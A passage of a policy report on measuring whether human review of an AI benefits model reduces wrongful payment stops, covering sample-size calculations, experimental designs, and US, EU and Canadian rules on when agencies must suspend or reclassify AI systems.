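If the measured catch rate is 60% across 92 cases, the margin of error is 10 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 50% and 70%. Halving that margin takes four times as many cases. This estimate is for the whole team. An equally precise estimate for each of three caseworkers would take 92 cases per person.

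Seeding can also raise the catch rate it is meant to measure, because people catch more errors when errors are common. If the agency added 92 errors to a single month's work, the share of wrong recommendations would rise from 10% to nearly 18%. Spreading them over four months would keep the share near 12%.

To learn whether harm has fallen, the agency has to examine real cases. Officials who have not seen the earlier verdicts could take a random sample of the model's recommendations from before the review began, decide each case afresh and count the claimants who wrongly lost their payments. They would then do the same for a period after it began. *Statistical primer*, a guide to planning studies, gives a formula for the number of cases needed in each period:

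n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates before and after, and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits to 5% the risk of reporting a change when there was none. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a change of this size if one has occurred. For a fall in wrongful stops from 10% to 4% of recommendations, n is about 280. The officials would expect to find about 28 wrongful stops in the first sample and 11 in the second.

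| What the agency wants to know | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Catch rate of about 60%, to within 10 points | 92 seeded errors |
| Catch rate of about 60%, to within 5 points | 369 seeded errors |
| False reversal rate of about 5%, to within 2 points | 456 right recommendations |
| Whether wrongful stops fell from 10% to 4% | about 280 in each period |
| Whether wrongful stops fell from 10% to 7% | about 1,360 in each period |
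| Whether the model's errors rose from 5% to 10% | 433 in each period |

The last row matches a worked example in *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* on how often patients with broken ankles need a second operation.

At 40 minutes each, 280 fresh decisions take about 187 hours, more than half the time that a month of the review takes. An agency may prefer to check 100 cases in each period, but then even a fall from 10% to 4% would be statistically significant less than four times in ten. Finding "no significant change" in a sample that small is not evidence that the review failed. The weaker caseworkers from the earlier example, who catch 30% of the errors, would reduce wrongful stops from 10% to 7%. To detect that fall, the agency would need more cases in each period than the model produces in a month.

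If the agency already knows the earlier rate, perhaps because it checked every file, it can sample only the later period. The formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required* then gives a sample of about 158 cases to detect the same fall from 10% to 4%. The smaller sample is enough only if the earlier rate is right.

Some harms are so rare that a sample may contain none. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons who reported no complications that if an event has not happened in n cases, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n, at 95% confidence. For example, if 0.3% of stopped payments led to an eviction, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 decisions would be 0.997 to the thousandth power, or about 5%. Finding no evictions in 1,000 decisions is therefore still consistent with a rate of about 0.3%, which would mean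 three evictions a month at the agency.

The rule assumes that the agency would have noticed any eviction. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. If only one in ten evicted claimants would ever tell the agency, a month without reports is consistent with a true rate as high as about 3%, or 30 evictions.

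### When nobody learns the right answer

After the agency stops a payment, the claimant may find work, move away or give up, and the agency may never learn whether the stop was right. But if it keeps paying someone who no longer qualifies, next year's tax records may well reveal the mistake. Managers will therefore hear about many of the 45 payments that caseworkers wrongly continued, but few of the 40 wrongful stops that caseworkers missed. They may conclude that the caseworkers are too lenient and press them to approve more stops.

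The best remedy is to look for the answers rather than wait for them. The US food-assistance programme does this for the people it pays. Chohlas-Wood describes how state staff draw a random sample of recipients each month, and auditors re-examine their files, interview them again and gather new information. But a sample of recipients can't reveal households that a state wrongly refused, so the benefits agency would need the same kind of audit for people whose payments it has stopped.

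Some of those claimants will be hard to find. Suppose auditors draw 280 cases, reach 224 of the claimants and find nine wrongful stops, or 4%. The rate for the full sample could be anywhere from about 3%, if every stop among the missing 56 was right, to 23%, if every one was wrong. The agency can't assume that the missing claimants resemble the others, because people who have lost their homes are harder to reach. Finding more of the 56 would probably improve the estimate more than adding claimants who are easy to reach.

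An organisation can also lower its reported error rate by choosing to leave out difficult or disputed cases, even if its decisions haven't improved. In Yorke's experiment on sorting parliamentary questions, the default set-up of GPT-4o agreed with the human coders on 69.6% of the questions. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight set-ups gave the same label, agreement rose to 79.0%, though no labels had changed.

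If the law allows it, the agency could also keep paying a small random group of claimants whose payments it would otherwise stop, and then check later records. This costs money, but any mistakes would favour the claimants.

### What would have happened anyway

Organisations usually add safeguards after something has gone wrong, so a simple before-and-after comparison is misleading. Suppose the model's true error rate is a steady 7% and the agency checks 100 random files a month. It will find seven errors in an average month, but chance alone will typically produce about 11 in the worst month of the year. If managers add caseworker review after that month, the next check will probably find about seven model errors again. Managers may credit the review with a fall of more than a third, although the check counts only errors in the model's recommendations, which the review does not change.

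Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A longer baseline reduces the problem, since the average of the six months before the review is less likely to be unusual than the single month that caused alarm. But it doesn't help if the provider repairs the model the week the review begins, or if seasonal work ends and claimants' earnings become simpler.

Random assignment helps separate the effect of the review from these other causes. The agency could let a computer choose at random which recommendations go to a caseworker, then have officials take about 280 cases from each group and decide them again from scratch. A repair to the model or a change of season would affect both groups alike, so a large difference in wrongful stops would most likely come from the review. If the caseworkers have time for only 600 of the 1,000 cases, and the agency will act on the other 400 regardless, a lottery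 is also a reasonably fair way to choose which cases they review.

Withholding review is harder to justify when the agency could afford it for everyone. In that case, the agency could review every file and randomly vary the method. For half the files, caseworkers would see the model's recommendation at once, and for the others only after recording their own view. Comparing the two groups would show which method catches more errors, but not how much better either is than no review.

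A compromise is to introduce the safeguard in stages. Suppose the agency has four offices, each with 250 recommendations and about 25 wrongful stops a month. It starts the review in one office at a time, in random order. If wrongful stops fall to ten in the first office and stay near 25 in the other three, the review is the likely cause. If they fall to ten in all four offices, the cause is probably a fix by the provider.

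When offices adopt a safeguard at different times, a fall in risk at one office in one month is weak evidence that the safeguard worked, because that office's manager may be unusually good. The evidence is stronger if the same fall follows each start. Cases from the same office tend to be similar, so this design usually needs more of them than a test that assigns the safeguard to individual files at random. Its main advantage is that every office eventually gets the safeguard, and an agency that has to train its caseworkers in batches would stagger the start anyway.

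### Two studies from November 2026

The results of two recent studies depend on how well reviewers perform, but neither study observed any reviewers. Chohlas-Wood simulated checks on food-assistance payments without having an AI system read any files. He trained the risk scores on audit records from fiscal years 2022 and 2023 and ran the simulation on records from 2024. He assumed which kinds of auditor-found errors an AI system could see in the documents and had a computer flag 80% of those errors at random. He then added enough false flags to make one flag in five wrong.

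When reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that the AI flags, flags and risk scores together bring 26 of the 27 jurisdictions below the 6% error threshold, and flags alone bring 19. When reviewers correct only 60%, the numbers fall to 24 and 17.

Chohlas-Wood also tested a weaker AI, which flags only 60% of the errors it could see, while keeping reviewers at 80%. As with the weaker reviewers, the flags lead to corrections of 48% of the visible errors instead of 64%. Flags alone again succeed in 17 jurisdictions, but the combination succeeds in 25, slightly better than with the weaker reviewers. This is because a case the AI overlooks can still get an ordinary review later, while a flagged case isn't searched again once the reviewer has dealt with the flag. A real agency could reduce this problem by searching a sample of flagged cases again.

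The reviewers' skill also affects the cost comparison. If ordinary checks succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, using risk scores alone typically costs 2.8 times as much as the combination, not seven times.

The simulation's results are optimistic because it uses the most effective set of checks for each state, chosen with hindsight, and because its data leave out households that auditors found ineligible, so most states start with a lower error rate than the official one. It also doesn't measure delays. Chohlas-Wood suggests first comparing AI flags with human assessments, then running pilots to measure how accurately and quickly reviewers handle the flags, which is a sensible order because the results depend so much on both.

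Yorke's study of AI assurance (the evidence an organisation needs before relying on a system) tested a rule that sends low-scoring labels to a reviewer. The rule sent between 0.9% and 41.0% of labels to review across the eight set-ups. No reviewers took part, so the experiment can't show how many errors would remain after review.

Yorke's figures give the limits of what human review could achieve. Under the default set-up, the rule for flagging uncertain outputs picked out about two-thirds of the apparent errors. Perfect reviewers would have reduced the share of wrong labels to about 10%, while reviewers who changed nothing would have left it at 30%. Reviewers who corrected 60% of the wrong labels they saw and mistakenly reversed 5% of the correct ones would have left about 19% wrong. When the model reasoned before answering, almost no outputs reached reviewers, so even perfect reviewers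 would have left 31% of the labels wrong. An organisation with that set-up could still truthfully report that a person checks every output the system marks as uncertain.

The experiment covers one model and one task. Yorke ran 17 set-ups, but the labels and scores for only eight survived after a cloud environment was deleted.

Yorke also examined 37 British and EU policy documents on AI in public services. Under both sets, organisations are expected to test their systems and have people oversee them, but can choose many of the measures and pass marks themselves. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test against metrics and thresholds set in advance, which at least stops them from choosing a pass mark after seeing the results. In an example threshold from a British government testing framework, reviewers should find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. The benefits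 agency's model would meet that threshold, since 10% of its recommendations are wrong.

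## When a safeguard is enough and when the system must stop

The benefits agency can measure how many wrongful stops remain after caseworkers have reviewed the model's recommendations, but it still has to decide whether that number is low enough to keep using the model. US and European rules both leave much of this decision to judgement, but their defaults are opposite. A US federal agency may generally keep a system running while it tries to reduce the risk. Under the EU's AI Act, an organisation that has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk must suspend it, although this duty does not apply yet.

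### Rules in the United States, the EU and Canada

OMB's 2025 memorandum requires federal agencies to apply "appropriate mitigations" to the problems they find and to stop using the AI if proper mitigation is not possible. Separately, agencies need a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that is not performing at an appropriate level.

The other ground for stopping a system is that required precautions are missing. OMB lists seven minimum practices for high-impact AI, including testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring and appeals. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document them, and had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not comply. Compliance doesn't guarantee that a system is harmless. If the benefits agency were federal, it could complete all seven practices and still wrongly stop 100 payments a month.

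How strict the rule is depends on what counts as "proper" mitigation. If the measure must reduce the risk enough, the rule is about as strict as paragraph F of the 2024 memorandum. If any reasonable effort counts, the rule has the same loophole as OMB's 2023 draft, because an agency can nearly always add a reviewer.

Under the European Commission's text of Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act, deployers must suspend a system when they "have reason to consider" that it may present a risk even when used according to its instructions. They must also inform the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority without undue delay. The benefits agency could set up its caseworker review during the suspension, but it could not use the model's advice to stop payments until the suspension ended.

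The duty to suspend is less strict than it looks because "risk" has a technical meaning here. The Act takes the term from a 2019 EU regulation on product safety checks, which covers products that could harm people or public interests more than is reasonable and acceptable for their intended purpose. A deployer that considers its error rate acceptable could therefore conclude that it has no duty to suspend. Both the European and the American rule depend on what counts as acceptable risk, but neither sets a numerical threshold.

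According to the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider with reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Withdrawal keeps a system from reaching new customers, and recall takes it away from existing ones. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the cause, working with the deployer if the deployer reported the risk.

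National authorities can overrule both. The European Commission's *Article 79* requires them to evaluate a system when they have sufficient reason to think it presents a risk, with particular attention to vulnerable groups. If the system breaks the Act, they must order its operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the operator does not do enough, they must restrict or ban the system in their country. Holistic AI's *Article 82*, a copy of the law published by a company that sells compliance services, covers high-risk systems that meet every requirement of the Act but still present a risk. The authority must require the operator to remove that risk, and the European Commission then decides whether the national measure was justified. OMB's memorandum has no equivalent, since it leaves each agency to judge its own systems.

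Most of these European duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the benefits model, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 20 and 26 are among the postponed rules. According to the timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, Articles 79 and 82 have applied since August 2026. But the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements are postponed, so an authority probably has little to enforce against a benefits model yet.

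The postponement also affects which safeguard an organisation is likely to choose. The Act will cover a high-risk system already in use on the starting date only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A provider therefore has a reason to avoid redesigning an older system that has developed a fault, because a major redesign would bring in all the new duties at once. Adding caseworkers does not change the design, so organisations may rely on human review where retraining would have been the better remedy.

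Canada decides how much human involvement a system needs before the system is used. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts systems into four levels by their effects. At levels I and II, where the effects are usually reversible and brief, a system may decide by itself. At level III, where the effects can be hard to reverse, and level IV, where they are often irreversible, a person must make the final decision. The head of the department must also approve a level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a level IV system. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, amendments in June 2025 strengthened testing, monitoring and senior accountability.

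The levels are a poor guide to whether a system has become too dangerous, though grading decisions by reversibility makes sense because an appeal can repair a reversible mistake. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire that sets the level, covers the duration and reversibility of a decision, its context and the risks of the data. If errors at the benefits agency doubled, the level would probably stay the same. The 2023 directive requires departments to monitor outcomes, but does not set a point at which they must stop. For the most serious decisions, it relies on a human decision-maker, who may miss most of the machine's errors.

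### The argument for mitigating first

An agency that wants to keep a faulty system running while it adds a safeguard needs four claims to be true:

1. Stopping the system would harm the people it serves.
2. The agency can put a safeguard in place soon.
3. The safeguard will bring the risk down to an acceptable level.
4. If it does not, somebody will notice and stop the system.

Together these claims make a good case for continuing, but each needs its own evidence, and agencies tend to offer it only for the claim about speed.

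Stopping a system does the most harm when the system looks for people in danger. In 2026 the US Coast Guard retired "FLIR 280 HD", an AI tool for detecting people in distress in the water (FedScoop, *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*, 2026). If nothing as good took its place, some people may be harder to find. If the agency switches off the benefits model, by contrast, payments continue and no claimant loses money by mistake, but about 900 people a month who no longer qualify keep being paid until somebody finds them another way. The agency can fairly reply that this money comes from taxpayers, and that a mistaken payment may later become a debt. Those are real costs, but they fall mostly on the public budget, and the agency should not describe them as harm to the claimants whose payments it is wrongly stopping.

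The harm from stopping also depends on whether the agency has a fallback. If a hospital can no longer read scans without its model, switching the model off immediately would put patients at risk. That risk justifies using the model for as long as it takes to rebuild the manual service, but not if the hospital puts off rebuilding for years.

A manager can order a safeguard the day a risk is found, but it may take much longer to start working. Suppose the benefits agency needs six weeks to hire and train reviewers. If the model keeps running, about 140 people will wrongly lose a payment before the first review. The agency could instead pause the model until the reviewers are ready. If it can borrow experienced staff and needs only two weeks, roughly 450 people who no longer qualify would receive up to two weeks' extra money, and about 50 people whose payments the model would have wrongly stopped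 would keep them until a caseworker could look at their cases. Adding safeguards while the model runs looks attractive mainly when the only alternative is stopping it for good. A short pause gets most of the benefit of both, unless even a brief interruption is dangerous.

The evidence is least favorable to the claim that the safeguard will work well enough. If reviewers caught errors at the same rate as the Allegheny County hotline workers (43%), 57 wrongful stops a month would remain. At the rate of the radiologists in the mammography study (28%), 72 would remain. Both figures are above the old level of 50. The agency's best reply is to combine measures. If people decide the 200 cases of part-time workers, which contain 60 of the errors, and reviewers catch 43% of the other 40, about 23 wrongful stops remain, plus any mistakes people make in the 200. A well-chosen combination may therefore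 work well enough even if review alone does not.

People may also miss a failure, or notice it and not act. The officials who would have to stop a system are often the ones who bought it, defended it in public and planned their budgets around it. In Britain, police inspectors were still finding weak checks on face-search matches two years after police chiefs had learned of the bias. An agency can reduce this risk by making stopping the default. Before the safeguard starts, the agency would write down what it will measure, by what date, what result would justify continuing and which official will decide. If that official has not approved the results by that date, the model's recommendations would no longer take effect.

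The plan also has to cover unclear results, which are likely. Suppose the agency's limit is 5% wrongful stops, and officials find 4% in a random sample of 280 cases. The margin of error is about 2.3 percentage points, so the true rate could be as high as 6.3%. The decision then depends on the burden of proof. The agency keeps using the system if it has promised to stop only when the rate is clearly above 5%, but stops if it has promised to continue only when the rate is clearly below 5%. To meet the second rule with a measured rate of 4%, the agency would need about 1,475 cases, which would take officials nearly 1,000 hours to decide afresh.

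The stricter test is right for severe harm, but it could force an agency to abandon a good safeguard because it cannot check enough cases in time. The agency could avoid this by using the model on only some of its usual cases until the results are clear, so that fewer people bear the risk in the meantime.

The argument mostly fails when the harm is permanent. If an organisation checks whether a safeguard prevents deaths by counting deaths, people die during the check. The organisation can instead pause the system, test the safeguard on seeded cases or a closed track, for example, and restart only if the tests go well.

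### Who decides what is acceptable?

OMB's memorandum sets out a procedure for accepting risk but never defines acceptable risk. The agency's impact assessment must describe the AI's expected benefit compared with existing processes, and the potential effects of using it and of not using it. A reviewer inside the agency who took no part in developing the system must comment on the assessment before the person who accepts the risk signs.

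The official who accepts the risk may be fairly junior. Agencies must enable trained and accountable officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to accept risk, and OMB encourages agencies to pick officials who answer for what the AI is supposed to achieve. Such an official knows the work, can act quickly and can't later claim that nobody was responsible, but may be under pressure to meet a savings target and bears none of the risk personally. At the benefits agency, the head of the payments team could accept 40 wrongful stops a month on behalf of households that have never heard of the model. The independent reviewer can object, but OMB gives the reviewer no veto.

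Canada sends the decision to more senior officials as the possible harm becomes more severe, and the EU will let an outside authority overrule the operator. Both methods take time. The official who runs the programme could reasonably accept small, reversible risks and leave the rest to someone whose own results do not depend on the system. OMB's signature requirement is worth keeping in both cases, since many organisations accept risks without anyone deciding to.

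### Three standards for acceptable risk

The easiest standard to defend, for whoever signs off on a system, is that it must do no worse than the process it replaced. OMB's comparison with existing processes supports this standard, although the memorandum does not make it a test for stopping. An agency can apply the standard only if it knows how often the old process went wrong, and few agencies measured that before they automated. The agency also has to choose whether to compare error rates or the total number of people harmed. Australia's Department of Human Services went from investigating about 20,000 mismatches a year to expecting about 783,000 under Robodebt. Even with the same error rate, the new process would have harmed about 39 times as many people.

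Another standard requires the benefits to outweigh the harms. The agency must then consider what the system is for, and it can justify a system that does something no earlier process did. The standard also allows large gains for many people to outweigh severe losses to a few, and the agency has to decide how much weight to give each.

The strictest of the three standards forbids any serious violation of rights, however rare. It protects people whose harm would not show up in an average. Taken literally, it also forbids every system or human office that decides thousands of cases, because all of them sometimes make grave mistakes.

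These standards lead to different conclusions when some of the harm is irreversible. Suppose caseworkers without the model wrongly stopped 80 payments a month, and two of those claimants lost their homes. With the model and a review, wrongful stops drop to 40 a month, but four claimants lose their homes because the model's errors fall on people without savings.

The system causes fewer wrongful stops than the old process but more evictions, so the agency can't apply the "no worse than before" standard until someone decides which to count. Weighing benefits against harms means comparing 42 fewer wrongful stops that cause only a temporary loss with two more evictions. The system passes that test if an eviction is less than 21 times as bad as one of those temporary losses, and reasonable people could put the ratio at five or at 500. Both the model and the caseworkers who came before it fail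 the strict standard.

The agency may be able to avoid the choice by making the harm reversible. For example, it could keep paying the part of the benefit that covers rent until the claimant has had time to appeal. This would cost money in the 900 correct cases. However, repaying a claimant later can at least partly make up for a missed grocery budget, but usually not for a lost home.

A system can also be better on average but worse for one group. Suppose 800 of the agency's 1,000 cases involve people in steady jobs and 200 involve casual workers, and the old process wrongly stopped 10% of payments in each group.

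| Arrangement | Wrongful stops, steady jobs | Wrongful stops, casual workers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old process for everyone | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Model for everyone | 16 | 34 | 50 |
| Model for steady jobs, old process for casual workers | 16 | 20 | 36 |

The model halves total errors, so it passes both the comparison with the old process and the weighing of benefits. But it raises the error rate for casual workers from 10% to 17%. Under the strict standard, the outcome depends on whether this increase amounts to unlawful discrimination, which is more likely if casual workers belong disproportionately to one ethnic group or sex.

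The last row is better than the other two because stopping the model for one group reduces the total further and leaves nobody worse off than before. The example suggests that an agency should compare its system with the best arrangement it could run now, not only with the process it used years ago. This approach requires the agency to be able to tell the groups apart, and it may be illegal to treat people differently by race or sex.

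The strict standard works well when the method itself is at fault. Robodebt charged people money without a lawful basis, and reducing its error rate would not have made those charges lawful. The EU has similarly banned AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual images of children. The ban applies from 2 December 2026.

Even this ban includes a test of safeguards. The European Union's explanation of the amendment distinguishes systems intended to produce such images from systems that merely can, such as a general image generator. A provider of the second kind breaks the law if the images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and it lacks "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent them. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. Limiting image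 generation to paying subscribers, as xAI first did with Grok, would be unlikely to pass. An absolute rule can define unacceptable outcomes, but for a system with many uses, somebody still has to judge how well the safeguard works.

An agency could apply the standards in order, first asking whether the method is lawful and stopping the system if it isn't. Next, it would look for any group that the system leaves worse off than an available alternative would, and change the arrangement for that group. Last, it would weigh the remaining harms against the benefits, using weights written down beforehand. The agency would still need judgement, but it could not use a good average result to excuse an unlawful method or a fault that it could contain.

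### What US agencies did when the deadline came

The 3 April 2026 deadline was the first broad test of whether US agencies would stop using AI that lacked the required safeguards. FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, contacted 28 agencies about the deadline and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

Some agencies stopped using certain AI systems. The Department of Labor told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the standards, and NASA said it had removed such uses too. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It either retired four others or moved them back to the pre-deployment stage. The State Department retired one high-impact pilot.

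Agencies' statements did not always match their published inventories. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that monitoring was still in development and that nobody had completed the independent review. The State Department's two remaining high-impact uses had no information about appeals. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had one high-impact use in service that did not yet meet all the requirements.

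Other agencies, including the EPA and the Department of Energy, reclassified systems as not high-impact. The EPA did so for an AI records system, and the Department of Energy for two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. These changes may well be right, since an AI office assistant that drafts emails is rarely a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, neither answered FedScoop nor published an updated inventory.

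Almost no agency used a waiver. In FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025), most of 20 agency plans described a process for granting waivers, but no agency said it had approved one. By April 2026, FedScoop had found one in use at the Department of Energy. The waiver excused a tool that searches documents at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, even though the department did not class the tool as high-impact.

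Homeland Security's January inventory listed 51 active AI uses as high-impact and another 46 as presumed high-impact but "determined" not to be, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). The department thus exempted nearly half of the uses that might have needed the minimum practices. For most of the 46, it said the tool only supported a decision and was not the principal basis for it.

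One of the 51 was Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration agents had used since May 2025 to compare a person's face or fingerprints with government records. In January 2026, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had not finished its impact assessment or monitoring plan, and had no appeal process or suitable fail-safe. OMB's rule required the agency to complete these by 3 April or stop using the app. FedScoop described the app as in use after that date. The department did not publish an updated inventory until July, by which time it had generally filled in the fields for its high-impact uses. The public record does not show what safeguards protected people between the deadline and the July update. A partial government shutdown of more than 50 days had slowed the department, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, pointed out that officials had known the deadline was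 coming.

Agencies made other label changes in the July inventory. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers, gave no reason and deleted the safeguard information it had published. ICE moved a tool that captures licence plates back to a pilot, although it had been in operation since September 2025. ICE also gave no reason and deleted the tool's safeguard entries, all of which had read "in progress". Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that the least explanation was given for the decision that most needed one.

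ICE also retired two high-impact tools. One had scored immigrants since 2019 on how likely they were to abscond, and the other had screened résumés since January. Only one use in the department, a screening tool at the Transportation Security Administration, moved up to high-impact.

### The hiring memo and the incentive to relabel

On 27 August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, told agencies that many uses of AI in recruitment are generally not high-impact. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) lists among these uses drafting job announcements, helping officials evaluate applicants, checking files before a job offer and analysing completed hiring. Helping to evaluate applicants matters most, because it can include summaries, scores and proposed rejections.

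OPM accepts that human oversight by itself does not exempt a tool from being high-impact. But it reasons that an official who independently reviews the application, evaluates the logic and then adopts the result has supplied the justification for the decision, so the AI output is no longer a principal basis for it. The official should read the whole application package and be able to reach the same result from the original documents. If officials merely ratify the AI output, or if their written reasons only restate the AI's, the tool is high-impact regardless of how many people signed.

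The memo responds to a real problem: slow hiring hurts applicants and the public services that need them. OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* puts the average time to hire at 87 days and describes agencies as overly cautious about the high-impact rules. OPM's test is also good, within limits, because it depends on what reviewers actually do. Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, called the guidance generally positive in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), but objected that a tool can strongly influence who gets a job without counting as high-impact.

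If an agency decides that a tool is not high-impact because its officials review applications independently, the minimum practices no longer apply, including the monitoring and training that could show whether the review is independent. OPM partly addresses this problem by asking for accuracy checks on samples and for a new decision if audits show that the review is not working. But OPM also states that its memo imposes nothing stricter than OMB's, so an agency could treat those checks as advice.

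Experiments give reason to doubt that officials who read applications conscientiously will also judge them independently of the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues found that human-resources and banking professionals followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one. Time pressure also makes independent judgment harder. If 500 people apply for a post and each package takes ten minutes to read in full, officials need about 83 hours, so the AI saves them little time. The conditions that keep a tool out of the high-impact class therefore remove much of the reason for buying it, and managers will be tempted to shorten the reading while still classifying the tool as not high-impact.

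An agency could test whether officials review applications independently of the AI by having them decide a random set without its summary or score, and a similar set with them. If the AI's output changes who is approved, it is influencing the decisions, even if the review is recorded as independent.

Relabelling is attractive because of what OMB asks of an agency under each option:

| Option | What the agency must do | Can the tool keep running? |
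|---|---|---|
| Comply | Carry out all seven minimum practices | Yes |
| Waive a practice | Written risk assessment, report to OMB within 30 days, yearly recertification and a public summary | Yes |
| Treat the use as a pilot | Certification by the chief AI officer, and the minimum practices where practicable | Yes, on a limited scale and for a limited time |
| Decide that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact | Written notice to the chief AI officer and a public summary with reasons | Yes |
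| Discontinue | Stop safely | No |

An agency can avoid the minimum practices by reclassifying a tool as not high-impact, which requires no risk assessment or yearly renewal. A waiver takes more work and draws attention to the missing safeguard. As one would expect, FedScoop found dozens of uses that agencies had declared not to be high-impact, but only one waiver.

This pattern is evidence of an incentive, but it doesn't prove bad faith. Some of the original labels were probably too cautious, and a downgrade is justified if the agency has changed how it uses the tool, for example if immigration officers now check a person's documents before acting on a match. Without such a change, a downgrade leaves the same people exposed to the same errors, with fewer checks. Outsiders need to see an agency's reasons to tell whether a downgrade is justified, so the missing explanations at Homeland Security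 matter more than the number of downgrades.

OMB could weaken the incentive by requiring as much evidence to lower a label as to grant a waiver, along with an independent review and an expiry date for the decision. The EU, by contrast, has recently reduced what it requires. Providers who conclude that a system on the Act's high-risk list is exempt must still register it, and they originally had to include a short summary of their grounds. The 2026 amendments removed the summary requirement, so the public will see which exemption a provider claims but not why the provider thinks it applies.
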